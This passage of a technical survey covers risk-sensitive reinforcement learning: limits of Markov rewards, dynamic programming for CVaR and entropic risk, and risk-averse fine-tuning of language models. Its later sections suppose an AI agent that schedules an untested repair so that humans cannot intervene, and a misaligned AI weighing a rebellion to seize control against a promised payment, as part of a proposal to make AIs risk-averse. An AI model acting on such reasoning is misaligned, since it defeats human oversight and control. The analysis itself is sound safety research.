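because each side contains every action in every state exactly once. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the two unacceptable ones must be optimal too. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. As with the coin tosses, whether an action is right depends on what the agent does elsewhere.

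In another of their examples, which is less troubling, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks from the start because the two policies produce identical histories.

Other ways of specifying tasks can express some of these cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot induce but that reward machines and linear temporal logic can. A reward machine adds a small automaton that tracks relevant past events, and linear temporal logic states conditions that a run must meet. But linear temporal logic cannot express everything that Markov rewards can. When the environment and the policies are deterministic, a formula can only sort policies into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it cannot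 rank three policies from best to worst.

A ranking of individual runs cannot describe an attitude to risk. Agents that maximise the mean, CVaR or the expectation of any increasing utility function all prefer a completed run with a higher total reward. They differ only in how they rank distributions of runs, so a designer who wants to specify risk aversion has to compare policies.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to find a reward when one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works in three steps:

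1. Compute the occupancies of each acceptable policy, and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. Write down the requirement that all acceptable policies have equal expected reward, and that each of the others fall short by at least $\varepsilon$.
3. Use a linear programme to find the reward with the largest $\varepsilon$. If it is not above zero, no reward expresses the task.

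The programme is linear because expected reward is linear in the occupancies. The rewards must be allowed to take any real value. If they are restricted to a finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard.

Abel and colleagues tested the method on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, using 200 sets for each setting and usually four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest and did not also have to be equally good. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but random sets of policies are weak evidence of how often a realistic risk-sensitive task is expressible.

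They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. The tree from the first section shows how this happens with CVaR at 0.2. When the bad branch has probability 0.2, the best plan is to gamble there. When the probability is 0.3, gambling scores $-60$ and playing safe scores $-50$, so the best plan is to play safe. The probability of the bad branch doesn't affect how a Markov reward compares the two actions there. The reward can therefore single out the right plan for one probability but not for both, so a designer who is unsure of the probability cannot encode CVaR in it.

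### Only affine transformations keep the order

Economists usually make an agent risk-averse by replacing its payoff with a concave function of it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a designer can do this to the return $G$ of a run by changing the reward. Their theorem concerns two Markov rewards that put all infinite runs in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, the two returns must satisfy

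$$G_1=b\,G_2+a\qquad\text{with } b>0$$

A change of this kind doesn't affect the agent's choices, because ranking policies by the mean of $G_2$ gives the same order as ranking them by the mean of $G_1$. Once the designer has fixed the order of runs that are certain to occur, they can no longer adjust the agent's attitude to risk.

The proof relies on ties between runs. With $\gamma=0.5$ and possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a run with a reward of 2 on the first step and 0 afterwards has a return of 2, as does a run with a reward of 1 on every step. A new reward function that ranks runs in the same order must preserve this tie, so if it leaves the 0 unchanged, the largest reward must still be twice the middle one.

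More generally, take any three rewards. When $\gamma\ge0.5$, some sequence of the lowest and highest has exactly the same return as the middle one repeated forever. This is because the steps with the highest reward can be chosen to make up any share of the total discounted weight, much as binary digits can produce any number between 0 and 1. The new reward must preserve the tie, so the middle reward must keep its relative position between the other two. Applying this to every reward gives the theorem.

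A designer might still try, replacing the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 1.5. The run with a single payment then returns 1.5, and the run with steady payments returns 2. The agent is now averse to uneven payments over time, even when both runs are certain. It still ignores the risk that losses accumulate, as in Osogami's example of the twenty daily bills.

Skalse and Abate draw the consequence for the standard risk-averse utility functions. Unless the original reward ranks all policies equal, no Markov reward has a return equal to any of these functions of the original return:

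- exponential utility, $-e^{-\beta G}$;
- power utility, $G^{1-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>0$ and $\alpha\ne1$;
- logarithmic utility, $\log G$;
- quadratic utility, $G-\alpha G^2$, over the range where it increases.

They leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on the discount factor, but some lower limit is necessary. At $\gamma=0.1$, the first step carries 90% of the total weight, so later rewards cannot make up for a difference at an earlier step. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 then order all runs the same way as 0, 1 and 3, although no affine transformation turns one set into the other. A similar example exists for every discount factor below one third. Designers typically choose 0.9 or more, so this hardly matters in practice.

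The condition on runs is more restrictive. The theorem compares every infinite sequence of state-action pairs, including sequences that are impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one path leading to it and the rewards stop at the end, a Markov reward can produce any function of the original return, because the state determines the total so far. On the first section's tree, a designer could give a reward of $-e^{-0.05R}$ at the end of each path. In the bad branch, the gamble would have an expected reward of about $-60$ and the safe action about $-12$, so an ordinary agent would choose the safe action, as entropic risk requires.

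Skalse and Abate consider this exception unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would have different effects elsewhere. They raise the same objection about what they call modal tasks, such as always remaining able to return to the start. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task hardly depends on the environment. The objection is strong for an agent that must learn in unfamiliar surroundings, and weaker for a warehouse or a portfolio that the designer has already modelled. The theorem rules out a general method for expressing risk aversion as a reward, but it does not rule out designing a reward for one known task.

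### What a reward can still do

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers only utilities of the return, although they present it as a limit on risk-sensitive tasks in general. CVaR and the variance penalty are not averages of any fixed function of the return, so the theorem does not apply to them. The mixing argument does apply, even when the decision problem is a tree. The sure 0 and the gamble form a tree with one decision, and no choice of rewards at the ends of its paths can rank the two plans equally while ranking a coin toss between them lower.

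Fixing the threshold $z$ makes CVaR an expected utility, but the theorem does not apply directly, because all runs above $z$ now tie, which changes the order. However, in runs that contain only the lowest- and highest-paying steps, the old return and the return under any new reward are both straight-line functions of $w$, the share of discounted weight on the highest-paying step. With $\gamma\ge0.5$, $w$ can take every value from 0 to 1, so the new return is a straight-line function of the old one. It therefore cannot have the kink at $z$ that CVaR needs, or the jump that a fixed target needs.

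All these results concern the ranking of policies. If the designer wants only one particular deterministic stationary policy, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reward that always works. It is 1 for the policy's action in each state and $-1$ for any other action. Such policies include the plan to gamble in the bad branch, which is best for CVaR measured at the start, and the best plan under nested CVaR in an infinite-horizon discounted problem.

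In Abel and colleagues' second experiment, a standard Q-learning agent learned caution in this way. The agent moved on a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways with probability 0.35. Under the two acceptable policies, it never aimed at the fire, and in cells beside the fire it chose a safe sideways action and relied on slips to make progress. When trained on a reward from the linear programme, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and $-1$ for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies.

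This approach works only if the designer knows the right policy before constructing the reward. It also gives poor guidance to an agent that has not fully learned the policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reward penalizes a harmless departure from the policy as much at that step as one that leads to disaster. Skalse and Abate defend studying whole rankings of policies for a related reason. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

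The approach also does not extend to every policy. When the best plan for CVaR depends on the running total, no Markov reward on the original states can make it the only optimal plan, because some policy that ignores the total will do equally well. The same is true of a policy that must act at random. In Skalse and Abate's example, any Markov reward that makes it optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also makes it optimal to always play rock.

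An objective can be time-consistent even if no Markov reward can express it. Entropic risk is time-consistent, but no Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of the three policies in the two-step example. Any objective that can be expressed as an expected Markov reward with a fixed discount factor is time-consistent, because it obeys the Bellman equation.

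## Which objectives dynamic programming can optimise, 2019 to 2026

Dynamic programming, the backward calculation behind the Bellman equation, can sometimes be used even for an objective that no Markov reward can express. It may work for evaluating a fixed policy but not for finding the best one. For example, Sobel's equations give the exact variance of any stationary policy, but policy improvement with a variance penalty can fail to find the best policy.

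### Evaluating a fixed policy

In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues asked which statistics of the return an agent can compute exactly by working backwards. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if a formula that works in every MDP can compute their values in a state from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics in the next states. The mean alone is Bellman closed, and so are the mean and variance together. The variance alone is not, because it also depends on the mean returns from the next states.

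CVaR is not closed by itself either. In the first section's tree, the gamble in the bad branch and a certain loss of 100 both have a CVaR of $-100$ at level 0.2. But the CVaR of the whole run is $-40$ if the branch ends in the gamble and $-100$ if it ends in the certain loss, so an agent that stored only the branch's CVaR could not work out the CVaR of the whole run.

Without discounting, Rowland and colleagues' analysis leaves one family of closed sets among finite sets of averages $\mathbb{E}[h(R)]$: powers of the return times an exponential, $R^k e^{\lambda R}$, with $k$ running from 0 up to some limit. (Complex values of $\lambda$ add sines and cosines.) Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to compute these averages. Write $m_k(s)$ for the average of $R^k e^{\lambda R}$ from state $s$, and $r$ for the reward there under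 the fixed policy. Then

$$m_k(s)=e^{\lambda r}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,r^{k-j}\,m_j(s')$$

The power of a sum expands into powers no higher than $k$, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the agent never needs a statistic outside the set. With $\lambda=0$ the formula gives the moments of the return, and with $k=0$ it gives Howard and Matheson's exponential recursion. Discounting changes the exponent for the remaining return from $\lambda$ to $\lambda\gamma$, which makes it a different statistic, so only the moments can still be computed from the same set.

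This result covers averages, so quantiles need a separate argument. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that a quantile cannot belong to a closed set, whatever other statistics the agent adds. The largest and smallest possible returns can belong to one, even though they are not averages. For example, the smallest possible return from a state is the reward plus the discounted smallest return from any next state the agent might reach.

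### Filling in the missing distribution

If an agent's stored set of statistics isn't closed, the agent has to guess the rest of the distribution before each backward step. Rowland and colleagues call the rule for this guess an imputation strategy. A quantile agent usually treats its $N$ stored quantiles as $N$ equally likely returns.

The same shortcut fails for expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Expectiles lie closer to the mean than the extreme returns do, so treating them as sample returns narrows the estimated distribution. In Rowland and colleagues' tests, repeating this at every step shrank the distribution to a single point. They fixed this by searching, before each step, for sample returns whose expectiles match the stored values.

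Quantile estimates do not collapse in this way, but they still contain errors. Marthe and colleagues bound the error in an expected utility or a distortion risk measure for an undiscounted run of $H$ steps by

$$\frac{L\,H^2\,\Delta_R}{2N}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the range of a single reward. $L$ is the steepest slope of the utility function, or the largest weight that the distortion puts on any quantile, which is $1/\alpha$ for CVaR. Rounding a distribution to $N$ points moves its quantiles by at most $H\Delta_R/(2N)$ on average, and these errors can add up over $H$ steps.

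They tested the bound using 1,000 quantiles on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bound on the error in the distribution was about twice the true error. The errors in CVaR at 0.1 and 0.25 grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but were smaller than the bound by a roughly constant factor.

The guarantee is weak even in this simple case. At a risk level of 0.1, it allows an error of 24.5 in a CVaR whose true value is about 28. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take 245,000 quantiles.

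Rowland and colleagues bound the average error over all the stored quantiles when rewards are discounted. They also show that an agent cannot, in general, keep every quantile in such a set accurate at once. A small average error therefore gives little assurance to a designer who cares about the lowest few quantiles.

### Choosing actions as well

To find what dynamic programming can optimise, Marthe and colleagues imagine an agent that can store whole distributions without error. Working backwards from the last step, the agent computes the distribution of the remaining return for every action in each state, keeps the distribution with the best score, and passes it to the step before. If this procedure fails for some objective, a backward calculation that stores less will also fail.

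Their theorem is that for undiscounted runs of fixed length, the only continuous objectives that the procedure optimises in every MDP are the mean and entropic risk, with $\beta$ of either sign, or objectives that rank distributions as these do. "Continuous" here means that a small average shift in the quantiles has only a small effect on the score. The proof uses two properties that any such objective must have:

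- Independence, the axiom that Hammond defended: the agent chooses in each state without considering the other branches, so mixing in those branches must not reverse its choice.
- Translation: if one distribution scores at least as well as another, it still does after the same amount is added to every return in both. The agent chooses without knowing what it has already collected, so earlier rewards must not reverse its choice.

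For each property, a two-step MDP shows what goes wrong when an objective lacks it. CVaR lacks the first property, and the objective of the agent that counts losses three times lacks the second.

A continuous objective that satisfies independence must be an expected utility with some function $f$. Adding the translation condition, which Howard and Matheson started from, again restricts $f$ to linear and exponential functions.

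The theorem does not cover the worst case because the worst case is not continuous. An outcome with a tiny probability can change it by a large amount. An agent can still optimise it by working backwards and choosing the action with the highest worst case in each state. VaR is not continuous either, but it also fails independence, so working backwards does not optimise it.

The theorem implies that storing whole distributions gives the agent no new continuous objective that it can optimise exactly in every MDP using only the original state, though it may still succeed in a particular MDP. Distributional learning has other uses. Marthe and colleagues note that agents choosing actions by a distorted mean sometimes learn faster or earn a higher average return, perhaps because they explore differently.

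For entropic risk, an agent doesn't need the distribution at all. Marthe and colleagues point to a version of Q-learning by Borkar that learns it from single transitions:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow-\tfrac1\beta\log\Big[(1-\eta)\,e^{-\beta Q(s,a)}+\eta\,e^{-\beta\left(r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)}\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the agent keeps a separate table for each number of steps left. The update works because entropic risk is an ordinary average on the exponential scale.

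### Adding the accumulated reward

The translation property is needed only because the original state leaves out earlier rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues add Bäuerle and Ott's running total of those rewards, the stock, to the state, and then apply the same backward procedure to whole distributions. The objective now applies to the stock plus the remaining return, so the agent can choose differently after good and bad starts. Independence is still necessary, which Moghimi and colleagues restate as the requirement that the objective be "indifferent to mixtures".

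Discounting adds a second condition. Let $X_t$ be the stock at step $t$ and $R_t$ the return from then on, both in that step's units. Then

$$X_0+R_0=\gamma^t\,(X_t+R_t)$$

An agent that scores $X_t+R_t$ at step $t$ optimises the original objective only if multiplying all outcomes by $\gamma$ never changes how the objective ranks their distributions. The shortfall below zero meets this condition because it shrinks by the same factor. Under exponential utility, the ranking can change because the agent becomes less risk-averse as outcomes shrink.

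The table applies these conditions to fixed-length runs in which the agent uses the same objective at every step. An agent with a target $z$ starts with a stock of $-z$, so reaching the target means finishing at zero or above.

| Objective | State only, undiscounted | State only, discounted | With stock, undiscounted | With stock, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
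| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Probability of reaching a fixed target | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected shortfall below a fixed target | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected squared distance from a fixed target | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variance penalty with $y$ held fixed | No | No | Yes | No |

CVaR is missing from the table because it fails independence even when the state includes the stock. The agent can still optimise it using Bäuerle and Ott's method, which searches over starting stocks. For infinite discounted runs, the guarantee also requires the score to change at a bounded rate as the distribution changes. The expected shortfall below a target meets this requirement, but the probability of reaching the target does not, because it can jump.

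Ávila Pires and colleagues also allow rewards with several components. For instance, a designer could track damage separately from task reward and penalise only the damage above a limit in each run. This penalty is a softer version of the hard limit that conflicted with the reward axioms in the previous section.

They show that distributional dynamic programming can optimise some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, even when both use the stock. These objectives are not expected utilities, because the agent can turn any expected utility into an ordinary reward on the larger state. Nor are they continuous, because independence and continuity together imply expected utility. It is still unknown whether a designer would find any of them useful, apart from the worst case.

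### Discounting at a changing rate

Moghimi and colleagues remove the scaling condition by adding the time step to the state as well. The agent can then convert every outcome back into the units of the first step before scoring it. Adding the time step also allows weights $d_t$ that shrink at a changing rate, such as the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$, which halve after the first step but fall by only an eleventh after the tenth.

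They prove that backward induction finds an optimal plan if the run has a known, finite length and the objective is indifferent to mixtures. Entropic risk and the variance penalty with $y$ fixed now qualify under discounting too. For objectives that also require a search over the starting stock, such as CVaR, they bound the total loss from approximation by

$$2L\sum_t d_t\,\varepsilon_t+\frac{(1+L)\,\delta}{2}$$

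where $L$ is the steepest slope of the utility function, $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in the distribution at step $t$, and $\delta$ is the spacing of the starting stocks that the agent tries.

The form of discounting can matter as much as the degree of risk aversion. In their grid problem with six targets, each further away than the last, the best choices are:

| Objective | Discount factor 0.8 | Hyperbolic weights |
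|---|---|---|
| Mean | Second target: 70 or 0 | First target: 40 or 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | Third target: 40 or 10 | Fifth target: 70 or 20 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1.5 | Fourth target: 20 for certain | Sixth target: 40 or 30 |

Hyperbolic weights penalise the first delays more heavily and later ones less. The risk-neutral agent therefore chooses a nearer target, while the risk-averse agents, which already pass over the nearest gambles, go further for a safer payoff.

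Moghimi and colleagues' agent keeps the weights from the start of the run, unlike Strotz's naive agent, so it does not reverse its plans. Moghimi and colleagues nevertheless say that their framework captures preference reversals.

To test whether this helps, they trained agents with hyperbolic weights on 50 Atari games. The agent that kept its original weights outscored one that restarted the weights at every step in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also scored considerably higher than a version of the restarting agent that could see the time. Each game had only three training runs of 40 million frames each, a fifth of the usual length.

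Runs without end need further assumptions. The weights must have a finite sum, which hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$ do not, so Moghimi and colleagues cap the ratio of successive weights below 1. For entropic risk, they then bound the loss from ignoring risk altogether after step $T'$ by

$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta_R^2\,D^2}{8}$$

where $D$ is the sum of the remaining weights. With $\beta=0.05$, rewards that span a range of 10 and a constant discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 0.92 after 20 steps and 0.0017 after 50. The switch is cheap because discounting has made late losses small by then. If a late disaster would do as much harm as an early one, the designer should question the discounting before relying on this result.

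### How many samples a static measure needs

All these procedures assume the agent knows the transition probabilities. Chávez and Li ask how many samples it needs if it has to estimate them. They assume the agent can sample next states from any state and action, as with a simulator, and that every cost lies between 0 and 1. The risk measure must be the lowest expected value over a family of functions of the total cost. CVaR has this form. The functions must have slopes of at most $L$, and their parameters must lie in a bounded set.

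The agent estimates the probabilities and then solves the problem with the running total in the state. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ stages and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the total number of samples is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$\frac{SA\,T^3L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to evaluate a policy,}\qquad\frac{SA\,T^4L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to find a good one}$$

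The first rate holds only if the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the running total. Without that condition, the alternative argument adds another factor of $S$. Optimisation has an extra factor of $T$ because the agent uses the same samples to choose its policy and to evaluate it, so the errors cancel less.

The proof uses the variance decomposition behind Sobel's equation. The variances from successive steps add up to the variance of the whole run, which is at most about $T^2L^2$. Bounding each step separately would give a larger total. For a fixed utility function, Chávez and Li's rate improves on an earlier one by a factor of $T^3$.

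With ten states, five actions, 20 stages and an error of 1, the formulas give about 400,000 samples for evaluating the mean and 8 million for optimising it, ignoring constants and logarithms. These rates match the best possible ones for the mean, where $L=1$. For CVaR, $L=1/\alpha$, so at a risk level of 0.01 the general bound is 10,000 times larger than for the mean. That may overstate the difficulty, because the number of samples needed to estimate the CVaR of one fixed distribution directly from sample returns grows only in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

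Chávez and Li also treat control problems with continuous states, where random noise drives the transitions and its distribution does not depend on the state or action. The rates become $T^4L^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $T^5L^2/\varepsilon^2$. They lack the factor $SA$ because one draw of the noise gives information about every state and action at that stage.

Some risk measures have no finite bound on the slope. Chávez and Li study those in which an adversary multiplies each probability by a factor, with a limit on the average of some function of these factors. If that function grows faster than linearly, as it does for relative entropy, they can still bound the number of samples needed. They show that the problem is otherwise statistically intractable.

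This is because the adversary can then give a fixed share of the probability to an arbitrarily rare outcome. If it can move a tenth of the total probability to any possible outcome, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster to about 0.1, even though a million sample runs would almost certainly not include it. Under CVaR at 0.1, the adversary can make the disaster at most ten times as likely, so missing it in the sample affects the score far less.

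## Training AI agents to avoid rare catastrophes, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a task ends in a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise returns 0. The table gives the charge for this risk under each measure, which is the largest certain loss an agent would accept to remove it. The last two columns each show the charge with one input changed.

| Measure | Charge | Probability ten times higher | Loss twice as large |
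|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| VaR at 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Variance penalty, c = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.042 |
| Entropic risk, beta = 0.01 | 2.2 | 20 | 619 |
| Entropic risk, beta = 0.02 | 309 | 424 | 1,309 |

Only the two agents with entropic risk would take a precaution that removes the risk but reduces reward by 1. CVaR at 0.05 can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 20, so its penalty for the risk is 20 times the expected loss. For a penalty of 309, the risk level would have to be about three in a million.

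The two entropic charges are far apart because $e^{1000\beta}$ passes a million at $\beta\approx0.0138$, which lies between the two values of $\beta$. For a loss $L$ with a small probability $p$, the charge is about $pe^{\beta L}/\beta$ well below that point and $L-\log(1/p)/\beta$ well above it. At $\beta=0.02$, a tenfold error in the probability therefore changes the charge less than a twofold error in the size of the loss. For a one-in-a-million loss of 100, the charges are 0.0002 and 0.0003, so trials with small losses don't help a designer choose between the two values of $\beta$.

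The charge also depends on what counts as a run. If a run is a million independent tasks, the expected total loss is 1,000 and its CVaR at 0.05 is about 3,500. That is 0.0035 per task, compared with 0.02 when each task is its own run. Entropic charges for independent risks add up, so at $\beta=0.02$ an agent would accept a certain loss of up to 309 million to avoid the same risks.

None of these risk measures helps if the disaster is missing from the training data. A million sample runs will miss a one-in-a-million disaster 37% of the time, and no measure computed from those runs will then account for it. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The worst-case formulas for CVaR and entropic risk don't help either, because their adversary can only multiply probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. Importance sampling can make a danger appear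 more often in training, but only if someone has already identified it.

### Changing plans in use

A software agent that maintains a company's servers might damage a database and then have to choose between calling for help, which means a day of downtime, and trying an untested repair that may restore everything or destroy the backups. This choice has the same structure as the bad branch of the tree in the first section. An agent committed to CVaR at 0.2 may have planned to try the repair, because every outcome in the branch already lies below its threshold and it has become risk-neutral. But a supervisor would want the agent to be most careful at this point.

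An agent that recomputes CVaR can instead abandon a safe plan, as one did in the earlier example once the danger of a disaster had passed. An AI agent might replan like this by default. If it hands the rest of a task to a fresh copy of itself and passes on the risk level but not the threshold, the copy will calculate a new threshold.

A sophisticated agent foresees such changes and gains by restricting its later choices. In the server example, it might schedule the untested repair to run automatically, so that its more cautious later self cannot cancel it. In the disaster example, it would give up its permission to gamble. Scheduling the repair this way could also stop a human from intervening.

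The reversals are mathematical results, and Gagne and Dayan simulated committed and replanning agents on a grid. The server examples are inferences from those results. They rest on the assumption that an agent trained on a risk-sensitive objective will at least roughly pursue it. The fine-tuning experiments below do not test this assumption. Entropic risk and nested measures avoid the reversals but have the drawbacks already described.

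### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

Developers often adjust language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores each answer. Training then raises the language model's average score, minus a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The state contains the whole history and the score arrives at the end, so the language model does not need a separate running total of rewards.

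Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues replaced the average with CVaR in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). They object to limits on average harmfulness because harmless answers can then offset harmful ones. Their method generates batches of answers and at first updates the model using the whole batch. It then uses only the answers with the lowest returns, shrinking their share of the batch at a steady rate until it reaches the risk level $\alpha$. This gradual shrinking is Greenberg and colleagues' remedy for blindness to success. The model also starts from a version fine-tuned on positive examples, so it already produces some good answers.

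The update only approximates the CVaR gradient because it compares each answer's return with a learned estimate of that return, whereas the exact gradient would use the VaR.

In the experiments, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone or online comments without toxicity. The next table gives classifier scores for the answers to the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

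| Task | Model | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs. On film reviews, their standard deviations were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, so the gap between the two methods is uncertain. On the two toxicity tasks, the gaps were several times the standard deviations. The results for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, come from one run that covered only 70% of the training data.

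These scores are averages over the worst prompts rather than the worst answers, so a model could improve on them and still give an appalling answer once in ten thousand tries.

The risk-averse model also doesn't seem to have traded average performance for safety. Chaudhary and colleagues report that it did better than RLHF over all prompts, and on film reviews its average score rose from 1.57 to 1.76 as the risk level fell from 0.4 to 0.2. A model that already had the highest possible average could not improve this way. Part of the gain may come from moving further from the original model, since perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 46.3 to 48.6 over the same range.

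### One model for many risk levels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that accepts the risk level as an input, so that a user can choose it without retraining. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $G$ the score minus the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. A small network predicts the best threshold for each prompt and risk level, and training improves the thresholds and the answers together using the formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev. Another small network turns the risk level into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. These additions increase the number of parameters by about 1%.

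In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a tiny model, at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. The table gives the average CVaR at two of the test levels. The harmlessness task uses prompts from 19 categories of harm.

| Training | Harmlessness, 0.2 | Harmlessness, 0.8 | Film reviews, 0.2 | Film reviews, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
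| Fixed level of 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable level | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model came close to models trained separately for each test level, which scored 8.58 and 9.21 on harmlessness. The untrained model scored 0.98 and 1.63 when told which risk level to use.

On film reviews, adjusting the level could be useful because neither fixed model scored better at both levels. This comparison is less certain than it looks from the averages, as the standard deviations were about 0.2 to 0.26 across five training runs. On harmlessness, the model trained for the worst tenth of answers scored higher at both levels than the one trained for the worst nine-tenths, so a user would gain little from choosing a larger level.

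The same reward models provided both the training signal and these scores, and a model can learn to exploit their errors. Liu and colleagues therefore used a different language model to judge the answers. On harmlessness at a level of 0.2, it rated the separately trained model's answers above the adjustable model's 56% of the time.

Neither paper tests protection against a truly rare disaster. The smallest training level was 0.1, at which CVaR weights a one-in-a-million answer as if its probability were at most ten in a million. The few samples drawn for each prompt during training would also be very unlikely to include such an answer.

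### Worst answers to a prompt and worst answers in deployment

Liu and colleagues take CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. This differs from the CVaR of all the answers that a deployed model gives. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary and 10% are dangerous, and compare two models at a risk level of 0.1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise 5 | Always 10 |
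| Dangerous prompts | Always −20 | Always −30 |
| Average of per-prompt CVaRs | 2.5 | 6 |
| CVaR of all answers | −20 | −30 |

The per-prompt objective ranks B higher, although B does more harm on the dangerous prompts, where its answers are the worst tenth of all it gives. B's worst answers to ordinary prompts are better, which offsets this harm in the average. Both groups wanted to prevent this kind of offsetting between answers, but here it happens between prompts. The average of per-prompt CVaRs is also never lower than the CVaR of all answers, so a developer who used it to estimate risk in deployment would be too optimistic.

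Liu and colleagues describe Chaudhary and colleagues' earlier method as having the same per-prompt objective. But the earlier algorithm keeps the lowest returns from the whole batch, using one threshold for all prompts, so its objective is closer to the CVaR of returns in deployment.

If every possible answer to a dangerous prompt scores below a common threshold, the model should maximise its average score for that prompt, so it will prefer a gamble with a slightly higher mean to a reliable refusal. A separate threshold for each prompt prevents this. Choosing between the two means deciding whether to evaluate the plan before the prompt arrives, using a CVaR over all answers, or afterwards, using a CVaR for each prompt. This is the same choice as in the first section's tree, with the arrival of the prompt as the first random step.

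### Making an AI cautious about its own resources

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about their own money, computing power and other resources. This would be a second line of defence in case an AI turns out to be misaligned and pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

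The utility function they recommend is exponential:

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\beta w}$$

Here $w$ is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and the paper's main example uses $\beta=0.01$ per dollar. This utility function ranks gambles exactly as entropic risk does.

Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5 and bring it vast resources, and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it believes that it will receive a promised payment $x$ with probability 0.51. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating is worth more if

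$$0.51\,\big(1-e^{-0.01x}\big)>0.5$$

which requires a payment of about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98% of everything it could seize. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

In general, if the AI assigns probability $q$ to being paid and $p$ to succeeding, the payment must exceed $\frac1\beta\log\frac{q}{q-p}$. At $q=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, that is only $81. If $q$ is no higher than $p$ and the prize is large enough, no payment is enough.

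The AI must not be too risk-averse either. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at $\beta=0.01$ but steals when $\beta$ is above about 0.07. A less risk-averse AI would need a larger payment, but even if $\beta$ were 10,000 times smaller than in their example, the payment would be only $3.94 million, which they think could be worthwhile for a very capable AI.

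### Why the proposal uses a utility function

A tail measure such as CVaR would not make the AI cooperate. Both options leave it with nothing at least 49% of the time, so at any risk level up to 0.49 both have a CVaR of 0, whatever the payment. Above 0.5, CVaR includes part of the prize from a successful rebellion, and a large enough prize outweighs any payment. A bounded utility works because it limits the value of the prize.

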